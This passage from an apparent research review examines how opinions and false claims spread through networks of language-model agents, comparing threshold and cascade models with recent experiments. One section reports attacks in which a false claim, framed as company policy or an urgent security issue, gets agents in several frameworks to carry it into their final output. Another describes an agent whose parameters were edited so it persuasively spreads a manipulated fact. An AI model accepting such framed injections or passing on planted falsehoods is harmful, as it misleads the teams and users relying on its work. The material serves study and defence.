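Baumann and Starnini use two methods to compute a cascade from the measured response. The first reruns the simulation with a random draw from f in place of each query to the model. The second uses Gleeson and Cahalane's mean-field theory, which needs no simulation.

The theory has one unknown, the probability q that a randomly chosen link leads to a sharer. Suppose we follow a link to an agent with k contacts. If the agent isn't a seed, whether it shares depends on its other k − 1 contacts, each of which is a sharer with probability q. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible number of sharers among them, and F gives the chance that the agent shares at that number. Averaging over these numbers and over the degrees in the network gives a new value of q. We start from q = 0 and repeat the calculation until q stops changing. A similar average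 over all k contacts of a randomly chosen agent then gives the size of the cascade. This method adapts Granovetter's repeated calculation for a crowd to people who see only their own neighbors.

As an example, take a large random network where every agent has four contacts and shares once two of them have. If ρ is the seed fraction, the calculation settles where

q = ρ + (1 − ρ)(3q² − 2q³).

The expression in q is the chance that at least two of the other three contacts are sharers. With a seed of 5 percent, the cascade ends at about 7 percent of the network, and with 10 percent, at about 22 percent. With a seed of one ninth, it ends at about 34 percent. Above one ninth, the equation's only solution is q = 1, and everyone shares. One ninth is therefore the tipping seed, the starting fraction above which the cascade reaches at least half of the network.

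With four contacts and equal weights, the linear threshold model gives a tipping seed of about 15 percent, and an independent cascade with p = 0.25 gives about 20 percent. In both models, the cascade grows smoothly as the seed fraction rises, so an operator who watched the final sizes would have much more warning of a large cascade than under the two-contact rule.

The theory assumes that an agent's contacts are seldom linked to each other and that well-connected agents don't cluster together. Baumann and Starnini used three types of network that nearly satisfy this. Two are random networks, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five. The third is a Barabási–Albert network, in which each new agent links to three existing ones and is more likely to link to those that already have many contacts. Most of its agents have three to five contacts, while a few hubs have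 many more, up to 155.

On each network, 100 full cascades were run at each of up to 12 seed fractions. The mean-field theory, using the measured response, came close to the results for all four posts on all three networks, including whether the cascade jumped and at what seed fraction.

### Four posts

The posts differed most where the social signal was weakest. This table gives f for an agent when one of its two or three contacts has shared, and the tipping seeds calculated with the theory from the whole measured response.

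| Post | f(1,2) | f(1,3) | Tipping seed, average of 2 contacts | Tipping seed, average of 5 | Tipping seed, Barabási–Albert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.214 | 0.102 | 0.061 |
| Migration must be stopped | 0.04 | 0.02 | above 0.30 | 0.211 | 0.133 |
| The police should be defunded | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 0.135 | 0.099 |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.016 | 0.058 | 0.044 |

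In the full simulations, the tipping seeds for the four posts differed by a factor of 2.6 on the Barabási–Albert network and 3.5 on the random network with five contacts. Changing "limited" to "stopped" roughly doubled the tipping seed on both networks.

The gun post spread most easily on the sparsest network, where the other posts spread least easily. Agents there have few contacts, so for a small seed to spread, a single sharer must often be enough to convert an agent. Baumann and Starnini calculated how many further agents a new sharer would convert on its own on this network, which is similar to a reproduction number. It was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. Although 0.79 is below one, it is close enough that a seed of 1.6 percent tips the network when a few more agents convert after seeing two sharers.

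The posts also have no single ranking by contagiousness. When one of an agent's two contacts shares, the agent shares the police post more often than the milder migration post. The police post needs a smaller seed than the migration post on the sparse network, but a larger one on the two denser networks.

For an agent with three contacts, the gun post is thus close to a simple contagion, while "Migration must be stopped" is a complex one, even with the same model and prompt template. The researchers didn't test rewordings of the gun post, so its unusual result may depend on its exact wording. Other experiments have also found thresholds that shift with a claim's plausibility or source.

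### Leaving out the number of contacts

Measuring f separately for every k takes a lot of work, so a modeler would like to use a single average curve instead. Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured curves over all the degrees in a network, treating f as a function of the fraction m/k alone, and predicted the cascades again. They compared the cascade sizes predicted with and without averaging at 25 seed fractions between 0.5 and 30 percent. On the Barabási–Albert network, the predictions differed on average by 17 to 38 percent of all agents, depending on the post.

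The averaged response usually made cascades look too easy to start. Well-connected agents share when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared, and the average gives every degree the same weight, however few agents have it. On the Barabási–Albert network, agents with ten or more contacts are 11 percent of the population but account for 94 percent of the weight in the average. For the milder migration post, the average curve crosses one half when 20 percent of contacts have shared, while the curves for agents with three to five contacts cross it at 37 to 46 percent. The averaged response predicts that a seed of at most 1 percent will tip the network, but under the full response a seed of 4 to 13 percent is needed.

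For the gun post on the sparse network, the average errs in the opposite direction. It underpredicts the cascade by up to half of the network and does not predict the jump at all. When a third of an agent's contacts have shared, the average gives the agent a 0.45 probability of sharing, but the measured probability for one contact out of three is 0.82.

Part of the averaged response's error comes from weighting all degrees equally. Weighting each degree by how often a link leads to it reduced the average error across the twelve combinations of post and network from 0.140 to 0.076. On the Barabási–Albert network, the error then ranged from 0.042 to 0.148. However, no weighting worked in every combination, and this one made the predictions worse in three of the twelve.

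To isolate the effect of unequal degrees, Baumann and Starnini started with a network where every agent had seven contacts and moved links one at a time from less-connected to better-connected agents. The error is zero when degrees are equal, because there are no differences to average over. It grew to between 0.17 and 0.30 as the degrees became more unequal, while the average degree stayed at seven. The error also grew with inequality in networks with average degrees of 6, 9 and 12.

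The prediction is hard to repair with a correction factor based on the network, because a cascade reaches only certain combinations of m and k. An error in f(40,50) doesn't affect the prediction if the cascade dies before any agent with 50 contacts sees 40 sharers, while an error in f(1,3) may determine the outcome. To a first approximation, the error in the cascade's size is a sum, over all m and k, of the error in F times a weight. The weight depends on how often the cascade produces that combination and on how close the network is to tipping. For example, if each extra sharing link leads to 0.9 more, one extra link leads to ten in total, including itself.

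The weights are never negative, but the errors in F can have either sign and occur at different combinations for different posts. On the random network with five contacts, three posts had almost the same overall dependence on degree, yet their errors were 0.037, 0.073 and 0.113. A correction calculated from the network's statistics alone would be the same for all three.

Another shortcut is to measure agents in one large group where every agent sees all the others, and then apply the result to a network. Baumann and Starnini tried this with their largest case, k = 155. An agent with three contacts cannot see a share such as 20 out of 155, so a modeler has to decide what one out of three corresponds to. If it counts as a third of the group, it is far above the large-group threshold, and the smallest seed tips every network. If it counts as one member of the group, it is far below the threshold,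 and the cascade barely spreads beyond the seeds. The large-group response failed even on networks where every agent had the same number of contacts, with errors between 0.16 and 0.66.

### A threshold model with ten thousand numbers

Defenders of threshold models can fairly count this result as a success. The model that predicted the full simulations is a threshold model in which each agent's threshold distribution depends on its degree, and theorists had studied such models long before language models existed. It also predicted the cascades without being fitted to any of them, because all its response values came from queries to single agents.

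This agreement was close to guaranteed, as Baumann and Starnini point out. Each agent in the simulation makes one independent decision based on the post, m and k, and the researchers had measured the probability of that decision with the same prompt. Even so, the police post spread slightly earlier in the full simulations than its measured response implied, and on the two random networks the results were closer to the averaged response than to the full one. Sampling errors in f, amplified near the tipping point, might explain part of these differences.

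The model also lacks the simplicity that made the classical ones attractive. An independent cascade needs one probability, or one per link. For this model, the researchers made about two million queries per post, 200 for each combination, to measure roughly ten thousand probabilities. The number of combinations grows with the square of the largest degree. Nobody has shown that the probabilities vary regularly enough to measure only some combinations and interpolate the rest.

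The number of queries is manageable for small teams. No agent in the random networks had more than 18 contacts, so about 34,000 queries would have covered all 171 combinations. A reviewer that reads from two workers needs only f(1,2) and f(2,2), which take 400 queries for one claim. The harder problems are that each role and each claim may need its own measurement, and that most working agents remember what they have already said. If an agent becomes more or less willing after declining twice, its successive decisions are no longer independent and the product formula fails.

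Prediction is still possible when agents have memory. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same one of two words. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The researchers measured the model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, and simulations based on these probabilities closely matched runs with the language models. They could measure every case because two words and five encounters allow at most 1,365 histories. An agent that has read a 20-page discussion has far too many possible histories to measure each one.

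### What the wording of the prompt contributes

The threshold-like response might also come from the way the experiment presents the contacts. Almost nothing changes between queries except the sentence with m and k. The prompt equates sharing with support, and the instruction to maximize engagement gives the agent a reason to prefer popular posts. This design makes it likely that the answers will depend on the two numbers. Working agents seldom receive such a count. The warehouse reviewer, for example, reads two drafts and has to notice for itself that both rely on the same parcel figure.

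However, the prompt doesn't determine the shape of the response. An agent given both the fraction and the count could base its response on just one of them, but mistral:7b did not.

Experiments on majority-following offer a comparison, because their agents must work out the count themselves. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which later appeared in *Science Advances* under a slightly different title, gave an agent a list of all the other agents in its group, each with a random name and one of two opinions. The opinions were arbitrary letters, so there was no reason to prefer either. The agent then chose an opinion itself. If x is the fraction of the others that hold an opinion, the probability of choosing it was close to

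½[1 + tanh(c(2x − 1))]

for nine of the ten models tested. This is an S-shaped curve that passes through one half when the group is evenly divided. The number c, which the researchers call the majority force, sets how steep it is. With c = 2, an agent joins a 60 percent majority 69 percent of the time. With c = 0 it picks at random.

For most models, c fell as the group grew, which limits how many agents can agree. Below c = 1, a group hovers around an even split. Reaching full agreement in a reasonable time requires c to be about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. By this criterion, the limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest group tested.

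*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), a single-author preprint, repeated the measurement with the same prompt plus one sentence stating the tally. For GPT-4o, the decline with group size disappeared. Itkin concludes that the decline comes from reading a long list and has nothing to do with the social decision. But GPT-4o also showed no decline when asked only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues likewise found that list length made little difference to how well models counted. So GPT-4o seems able to find the majority in a long list when the question requires it, but doesn't reliably do so when asked for its own choice. The extra sentence also made the prompt longer, and Itkin did not control for that separately.

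If Itkin is right about the tally, counting can't explain the results for mistral:7b, because its prompt always stated the tally and its response still changed with k. A small model may react partly to the size of the number 20, regardless of the total. Repeating the queries with only percentages would test this.

Other models may be closer to the classical rules. In Itkin's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities in groups of every size. Their response is a step at one half, the curve Watts assumed, with φ = 0.5. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) also found step-like behavior, in which agents never adopted a claim without social reinforcement and almost always adopted it with reinforcement. Cascades there were larger on clustered networks than on random ones with the same degree, as the theory of complex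 contagion predicts for such strict thresholds.

When Niu and colleagues tested copies of grok-4.3, a single mistaken contact was about equally persuasive whether an agent had two, four or five contacts. For mistral:7b and the milder migration post, by contrast, going from two contacts to three halved the effect of a single sharer. How strongly a language-model agent discounts a lone adopter in a larger group therefore varies, but the two experiments differ in model, task and prompt, so comparing them can't show which of these matters.

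### Two effects of group size

Baumann and Starnini's results agree only partly with the earlier finding that majority-following weakens in larger groups, although they describe the two as agreeing. On the S-shaped curve, the probability that an agent chooses the minority opinion never exceeds one half, however small c becomes. But mistral:7b with 152 contacts was more likely than not to share a post once 8 to 12 percent of those contacts had shared it.

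The answer format may be part of the reason. De Marzo and colleagues found that models strongly preferred "yes" when the two opinions were "yes" and "no", so they used meaningless letters instead and swapped them at random. The sharing experiment, however, asked for a YES or a NO. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) also found low thresholds when they ran five language models through two choice experiments designed for people. The models needed less social support to adopt than the human subjects did.

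A constant preference for YES can't explain why the threshold falls as k grows. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a bias term h to the curve, which becomes ½[1 + tanh(c(2x − 1 + h))] and crosses one half at x = (1 − h)/2. To match the thresholds of mistral:7b, h would have to roughly double, from between 0.32 and 0.44 at 20 contacts to between 0.76 and 0.84 at 152.

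Within a group of fixed size, though, the two numbers c and h can be used to predict whether the group will keep an opinion that its members are biased against. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues fitted them for nine models and about 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels. To test the theory's predictions, they started groups with 95 percent of the agents on the disfavored side, for 20 pairs per model. The predicted boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that moved back to the favored one. These groups needed no separate measurement for each degree, because every agent saw the whole group.

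Group size can also change the outcome without changing how any agent responds. In the word-matching game of Flint and colleagues, an agent meets one partner at a time, and its choice probabilities depend only on what it remembers. Larger groups still settled on the same word more consistently, because chance variation in early choices, which can lead a small group to either word, averages out in a large one. Beyond a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

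For one word pair, Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred one word when it chose alone, but groups of six or more came to favor the other. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have predicted the groups' preference correctly, although the full set of measured responses did.

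## How content, framing and source change transmission

Unlike a germ, a message affects a language-model agent only because the agent reads it. A fixed transmission probability p doesn't account for the agent's ability to compare a claim with its other documents, consider who sent it, and treat it as an order or as gossip.

In experiments that vary the message, the sender or the receiver, how readily agents accept messages has differed far too much for one average p to be good enough.

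### One claim, three presentations

Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim at the start of a team's task and checked whether it reached the final product. They either stated the claim plainly or presented it as company policy or as the answer to an urgent security problem. They did this in six frameworks and on three sets of tasks: data analysis, multi-step mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the claim reached the final product.

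| Framework | Plain, highest of the three task sets | Company policy | Urgent security problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 3.3 | 85.0 to 96.7 | 100 |
| MetaGPT | 46.7 | 98.3 to 100 | 76.7 to 96.7 |
| AutoGen and Camel | 5.0 | 95.0 to 100 | 98.3 to 100 |
| LangGraph | 11.7 | 100 | 98.3 to 100 |
| CrewAI | 3.3 | 31.7 to 51.7 | 33.3 to 46.7 |

Plain claims nearly always failed, except on MetaGPT's mathematics tasks, while framed claims nearly always succeeded in every framework but CrewAI. LangGraph has the same hub-and-worker layout as CrewAI, so the layout doesn't explain CrewAI's resistance. Asking agents to review their own messages before sending them did little to stop framed claims, which still reached 81 to 99 percent of final products in the three frameworks where the researchers tried this.

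These rates exaggerate the change in p, because a claim has to survive several steps to reach the product. If three agents in a row must each accept it independently, a success rate of 3.3 percent corresponds to p = 0.32 and one of 95 percent to p = 0.98, which is still a threefold difference on the same links. The success rates also don't show at which step the plain claims failed. If the first agent ignored them, framing affected whether the claim was seeded at all, but perhaps not how well it spread afterwards.

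Other changes of wording matter much less. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues had a model rewrite false facts in eight styles, including clickbait, rumor, propaganda and conspiracy theory, and gave the passages to single agents that had to answer a question. Compared with a plain statement of the false fact, no style changed the odds of a wrong answer by more than about a third. If an agent is wrong 40 percent of the time after reading the plain statement, its error rate with any of the other styles would be between 31 and 46 percent.

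The passage's content had a much larger effect. A false passage relevant to the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, and a relevant true passage raised it. Irrelevant or empty text changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except in one case, where the change was 19 points.

The two experiments may have produced different results because they changed different things. Becker and colleagues changed the tone of a passage that the prompt presented as extra information for the task, so the passage had the same status in every style. Presenting a claim as company policy or a security emergency changes that status, because the agent learns who is behind the claim and that it has to act. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and their tasks, models and measures of success also differ.

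### Plausibility, source and persona

Banerjee and Moghaddas separated some of these influences in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. Their agents judged forecasts of the form "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston". An agent can't look up whether such a forecast is true, and the researchers could make it less plausible by raising the temperature. The prompt told the agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast and asked for one word, ADOPT or DECLINE.

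They didn't need to ask repeatedly. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a score to every possible next piece of text. If a is the score for the start of ADOPT and d the score for the start of DECLINE, the probability of adoption is

1/(1 + exp(d − a)).

Repeating this for 0 to 10 accepting peers gives the whole response function for k = 10. The main model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba.

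The curves were S-shaped. Banerjee and Moghaddas summarize each one by its threshold, the number of accepting peers at which the probability of adoption reaches 50%. They interpolate between whole numbers, so a threshold can be a fraction. For a plausible forecast, the threshold was 3 when the peers were professional meteorologists and 9.4 when they were people known for spreading rumors.

The agent's own instructions, called its persona, mattered even more. Agents with a credulous persona adopted both plausible and implausible forecasts after a single peer had. Agents with a skeptical or hardened persona never adopted either, even when all ten peers had. Plausibility affected adoption only among agents with the intermediate, trusting persona.

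Other information in the context also changed the threshold. When the prompt mentioned a record heat wave or a cold snap, an agent needed far more peers before it accepted 22°C. A probability attached to the link can't represent this effect, because the sender, receiver and message stay the same and only the receiver's background knowledge changes.

The trusting persona weakens the evidence, though. Its instructions describe a person who tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept, unless it is clearly false, which is already a threshold rule that depends on trust and falsehood. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can follow such a rule in a graded way, but not that working agents would follow it without the instruction.

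The pattern was similar for Mistral-7B-Instruct and for a second kind of forecast, the length of the next morning's commute into Boston, but the thresholds differed. Mistral's thresholds for forecasts of 22, 35 and 45°C were 2.1, 5.2 and 9.9. Qwen's thresholds for commutes of 35 minutes, three hours and six hours were 3.3, 3.6 and 7.1, so it accepted a three-hour commute almost as readily as a normal one.

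### One dimension or three

A model with a separate threshold for every combination of claim, source and persona soon becomes unmanageable. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured 27 combinations, with three levels of each factor, and looked for a simpler description. When they shifted each curve by its own threshold, the curves nearly coincided, so the factors mostly move the curve sideways without changing its shape. They then fitted a formula in which the effects add up:

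threshold = average + claim effect + source effect + persona effect.

This accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the thresholds. It uses 7 independent numbers instead of 27, because the three effects of each factor must sum to zero.

They also arranged the 27 thresholds in a table, with a row for each level of plausibility and a column for each pairing of source and persona. After they subtracted each row's mean, a single pattern accounted for 98 percent of the remaining variation. They conclude that plausibility, source and persona all act through one dimension, which is how coherent the new claim is with what the model already believes.

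The 98 percent doesn't establish that source and persona work through a shared mechanism, because the additive formula would produce a figure that high with or without one. If the formula is exactly right, subtracting a row's mean removes the average and the claim effect, leaving the source effect plus the persona effect in every row. All rows are then identical, and one pattern accounts for 100 percent of the variation. The result does show that a change of source or persona moves the threshold by about the same amount for plausible and implausible claims, which is useful to a modeler.

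The additive formula was also fitted to the same 27 thresholds it was used to explain. It did less well for Mistral, at 80 percent, where an unreliable source pushed the threshold to its ceiling even for a plausible forecast. At the ceiling the agent already refuses everything, so further effects can't raise the threshold.

### From a few degrees to a different outcome

Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 agents on a network in which a few agents had many of the links. They made 15 percent of the agents believers and let the others decide in each of 15 steps whether to believe the forecast. For moderate temperatures nearly all agents came to believe it, and for extreme ones few did. For temperatures in between, runs with the same forecast and settings ended with either most agents convinced or few. For Mistral this range was narrow and lay around 34°C. A difference of a few degrees in the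 claim can therefore determine whether most agents come to believe it, even though it changes each agent's response only moderately.

In the same range, the shape of the network also mattered. Banerjee and Moghaddas compared a clustered ring, where an agent's contacts tend to know each other, with a randomly rewired network. Both had an average of six contacts per agent and started with 12 percent believers. For a forecast of 36°C, over 100 runs on each network, the average cascade reached 67 percent of the clustered network and 43 percent of the random one. The outcomes overlapped considerably, and in a randomly chosen pair of runs, the clustered network had the larger cascade about 68 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The difference was smaller for Mistral (83 against 65 percent) and for commute times (62 against 48 percent).

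Two features of the simulation limit how far this advantage of clustering carries over to other networks. First, the simulation rescaled each agent's contacts to 10 peers, so an agent with two believers among six contacts was told that about 3 of its 10 peers believed the forecast. The response therefore depends only on the fraction of believers, although Baumann and Starnini found that the number of contacts matters as well. Second, undecided agents decided again in every step, even if nobody else had changed their mind. An agent with a 5 percent chance of adopting per step would have a 54 percent chance of adopting within 15 steps. Weak claims therefore have many more chances to be adopted than under a rule where agents decide only when another contact adopts.

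### Beliefs that outlast their support

Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested whether agents give up a belief as easily as they adopt it. They told the agent that it already believed the forecast, said how many peers still accepted it, and asked whether the agent would MAINTAIN or ABANDON the belief.

They combined both responses in a network where some agents never abandoned the belief. They raised the share of these permanent believers from zero to 40 percent and then lowered it back to zero. The other agents all adopted the belief only once that share was substantial, but they kept it even after no permanent believers remained. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

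The area between the upward and downward curves measures how much the outcome depends on history. It was 0.067 for the plausible forecast, 0.096 for the borderline one and 0.252 for the implausible one. The implausible forecast needed the most pressure to take hold, but once everyone believed it, it was as stable as the others. With Mistral, the three areas were 0.000, 0.159 and 0.248.

In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment, a false consensus persisted after the permanent believers became ordinary agents again. Every agent's contacts still believed the forecast, and the agent's prompt included this information. No agent argued against the forecast, and no thermometer reading came in. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the consensus didn't collapse when nobody tried to correct it. Banerjee and Moghaddas go further and infer that a false consensus is far harder to remove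 than to establish.

The study uses only two small models, groups of 30 agents, and forecasts that no agent can check. The agents see how many peers agree and a label for who those peers are, but they never read a peer's argument. The warehouse reviewer, in contrast, reads two drafts that give reasons.

### Receivers matter more than senders

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, let agents exchange reasons. Two agents first classified the same short text independently, for instance as sarcastic or literal, and explained their choice. If they disagreed, one agent, the judge, saw its own answer and the peer's answer and explanation, then chose again. The researchers tested seven openly available models on sarcasm, sentiment and common-sense questions, and repeated each round ten times per text.

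They measured the change in the judge's behavior as

P(peer's label after the exchange) − P(peer's label alone).

The influence score averages the increases, so 0 means the peer had no effect and 1 means the judge always switched. Most scores for the larger models were above 0.5, so even a judge that starts with its own opinion is more likely than not to give it up after one message.

How much a judge moved depended more on the judge than on the peer. Across models and tasks, the judges' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for the peers'. A modeler who can't measure p for every pair of agents should therefore start by giving each receiver its own value, which is roughly what threshold models do.

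How sure a model seems is a poor guide to how easily it can be swayed. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for 98 percent of the sarcasm texts but abandoned it readily, with a score of 0.89. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave mixed answers for 58 percent of the texts but was the hardest to sway, with a score of 0.28. Size was not a reliable guide either. In pairings of a large and a small model from the same family, the small Gemma and Llama models influenced the large ones at least as much as the reverse, but the small Qwen model did not.

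The content of the explanations also mattered. In one test, Laustsen and colleagues swapped the two agents' answers and explanations, so that each judge read its own reasoning as if it came from the peer. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then moved less, with its score falling from 0.58 to 0.43, while gpt-oss-20b moved more, with its score rising from 0.11 to 0.39. Both favored the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b had written, regardless of which agent it was attributed to, so part of a sender's apparent persuasiveness comes from the text it sends.

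Some judges moved away from the peer's answer, which Laustsen and colleagues call backfiring. In the most extreme pairing on sarcasm, Qwen2.5 72B had an influence score of only 0.13 against Llama 3.3 70B and a backfiring score of −0.58. No classical cascade model allows backfiring, because in these models another adopting contact can only raise the chance of adoption or leave it unchanged.

But the backfiring score also counts cases where a judge just repeats its earlier answer. Suppose a judge on its own answers "sarcastic" in six runs out of ten, and the researchers then show it one of its "literal" answers together with a peer's "sarcastic". If the judge repeats "literal" every time, its score is −0.6, even though the peer's answer had no effect. When the researchers left out the judge's own earlier answer, Qwen's backfiring score shrank from −0.58 to −0.03, and its influence score rose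 from 0.13 to 0.76. Most of Qwen's apparent backfiring therefore came from repeating its earlier answer. That explanation doesn't work for Llama, whose backfiring score barely changed, from −0.27 to −0.23.

The scores come from single exchanges with two possible answers, and the researchers weighted rare kinds of disagreement the same as common ones, so the scores cannot be used as probabilities in a cascade model. They do show that an agent's memory of its own answer can matter more than anything its contact does.

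### Edited facts and ordinary mistakes

In early work on manipulated facts, *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) assumed that a dangerous agent has to be unusually persuasive. Before one agent joined a group chat, they trained its base model to support its statements with evidence and then edited a particular fact in its parameters. Its prompt contained no instruction to deceive, and its general abilities stayed intact. The other agents increasingly accepted the false fact as the conversation went on. Offensive falsehoods spread somewhat less well than neutral ones. The false facts persisted after the conversation ended when agents saved the chat and consulted it later.

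Ju and colleagues made their agent persuasive on purpose, so their results do not show how often an honest but misinformed agent would persuade others. Becker and colleagues studied such an agent two years later, in debates where one of three agents had read a false passage. Agents that had not read the passage followed a dissenting peer less often when that peer had read it. The estimates showed this difference for all three models on all three sets of questions, including the Llama-3.3-70B case mentioned earlier, and the difference was clear in seven of the nine cases. One reason is that a dissenter that has not read the passage usually has the right answer.

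The misinformed agent converted more peers because it disagreed with them more often. At the start of the debate, it disagreed with a given peer in 50 to 93 percent of cases, compared with 7 to 39 percent for an uninformed agent. Other agents switched to its answer 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 times for a dissenting uninformed peer. In cascade terms, a misinformed agent has more chances to convert a peer, but a somewhat lower probability p of succeeding each time.

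A correct answer can spread better than a false one. On common-sense puzzles, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81 percent of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25 to 28 percent of the harm of giving all three one. The gap was smaller on factual questions, where one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, didn't show it. A cascade model that uses the same transmission probability, p, for true and false information would overstate the danger of the false passage or understate the value of the true one.

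Speaking order affected transmission even when the agents and the passage stayed the same. Agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when it spoke last in each round, and in 0 to 17 percent when it spoke first. When all three agents had read the false passage, adding a single sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy in eight of the nine cases, by up to 18 percentage points when the agents voted on the answer. The warning did no measurable harm when the passage was true. Engineers can thus lower an agent's susceptibility without changing the network, so an estimate of p made before such a change may no longer hold.

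### When someone argues the other side

The cases so far involve only one spreading claim. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) compared this setup with one in which two persuaders argue for opposite positions. The study used 55 policy statements, four models from OpenAI and Google, and five small networks taken from Twitter, with 18 to 42 agents each. The researchers ran each combination twice for ten rounds, for a total of 4,400 runs.

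After every round, each agent except the persuaders rated the statement on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the seven possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, to get a position from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). Beforehand, they had also asked each model for its opinion without a network or conversation.

A single persuader usually pulled agents away from the model's initial opinion and toward the persuader's. With two opposing persuaders, the average agent ended close to the model's initial opinion, so one can estimate where opinions will settle by asking the model beforehand. The ranking of topics by final agreement was similar for all four models, with agents agreeing more with statements on climate and economic policy than with those on culture and social norms.

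In runs with two persuaders, each additional message that an agent saw directly from one of them was associated with a small shift toward that persuader in the next round. Over a whole run, these shifts add up to between 0.16 and 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. Messages that arrived through other agents were associated with smaller shifts, which add up to between 0.015 and 0.053 for the second persuader. Exposure was not randomly assigned, so these associations do not establish that the messages caused the shifts.

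With only one persuader, the number of messages an agent had seen barely predicted its next shift in opinion, although opinions moved a long way over the run. In an independent cascade, by contrast, every further message would add to the chance of conversion. The first few messages may have caused most of the change, or agents may have differed too little in how many they saw. The researchers also set each agent's starting opinion according to its closeness to the persuader, which makes it hard to separate the effects of exposure and position.

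Only 0.18 percent of the agents' messages explicitly stated a change of mind. Anyone who estimated p from such statements would conclude that almost no persuasion had taken place.

### A separate parameter for each message

The obvious repair is to let p depend on the message. Topic-aware cascade models do this in a disciplined way. Each link has one probability for every topic, and each message has weights that describe how much it belongs to each topic. The probability that message x passes along a link is then

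p(x) = w₁(x)p₁ + w₂(x)p₂ + …,

where the weights w add up to one. Suppose the warehouse planner convinces a worker with probability 0.6 on quantities and 0.2 on legal matters. For a message that is three quarters about quantities and one quarter about law, the model gives 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5.

This model can predict how a new message will spread only if the modeler gets the weights from the text before the message spreads and has estimated the link probabilities from other messages. A modeler who chooses p after watching the message spread has refitted the model to the outcome it was meant to predict.

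Xie and colleagues' results on real attacks are of the second kind. They fitted a separate β to each framework's attack runs, and the values ranged from 0.22 in CrewAI to 0.985 in LangChain. The final success rates they list beside these fits equal the averages over the two framed versions of the claim, so the fits evidently left out the plain version. Using LangChain's 0.985 to predict how a plain claim spreads would suggest that it succeeds almost every time, but it succeeded at most 3.3 percent of the time. The fits also match their own data much less closely than the codeword fits do, with an average squared error of 0.029, or a typical miss of 17 percentage points.

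A topic-aware model assigns the same p to a false claim whether it is presented as a plain statement or as company policy, because the topic is the same. It also assigns the same p to Baumann and Starnini's two migration posts, which differ by one word but need very different numbers of seeds. To predict how new messages spread, a model needs features beyond topic that influence agents, such as plausibility, apparent source and whether the message gives an order.

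Some evidence suggests that this is possible. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's additive formula, replacing experts with unreliable peers raises Qwen's threshold for a plausible forecast by 6.4. If another forecast needs 3.5 experts, the formula predicts that it would need 9.9 unreliable peers, without a new measurement. They could have tested such predictions by leaving some of the 27 combinations out of the fit. But a shift measured on one model may not hold for another, because the same change of source almost completely prevented adoption in Mistral.

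Becker and colleagues came closer to predicting a text's effect from the text itself, without first observing how it spreads. Before the debates, two other language models checked whether each false passage contradicted the right answer and supported the intended wrong one. On the two-choice questions, passages that met both criteria lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the rest. However, the check requires the right answer, which an engineer usually doesn't have, and the comparison covers only single agents.

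Asking a model for its opinion in advance takes even less effort. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, this roughly indicated where opinions would settle, but only when two persuaders opposed each other. To rely on it, an engineer would have to know whether anyone in the team will argue against the error. In the warehouse team, nobody does until the reviewer reads the drafts.

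None of these experiments estimated a model's parameters from one set of messages and then used them to predict the size of whole cascades for another. The result of such a test would depend heavily on how the messages were divided. If both sets contained plain and framed claims, a model with a parameter for each framing might do very well, but it would have no parameter for a framing that an attacker invented later.

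## How errors change as agents rewrite them

In a cascade model, agents pass on messages unchanged, even if every message has its own transmission probability. But working agents usually summarize a message, calculate from it or draw conclusions from it, and they sometimes correct it. Xie and colleagues tracked a codeword and counted it only when an agent copied it exactly, so their fit could not capture any of these changes.

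### From a wrong count to a wrong purchase

In the warehouse team, the planner's false figure is 40,000 parcels a day. Suppose the staffing worker assumes one sorter handles 200 parcels a day, so it asks for 200 sorters when 20 would be enough. The reviewer combines the drafts, writes that "labor will be the site's largest running cost", and recommends buying an automated sorting line.

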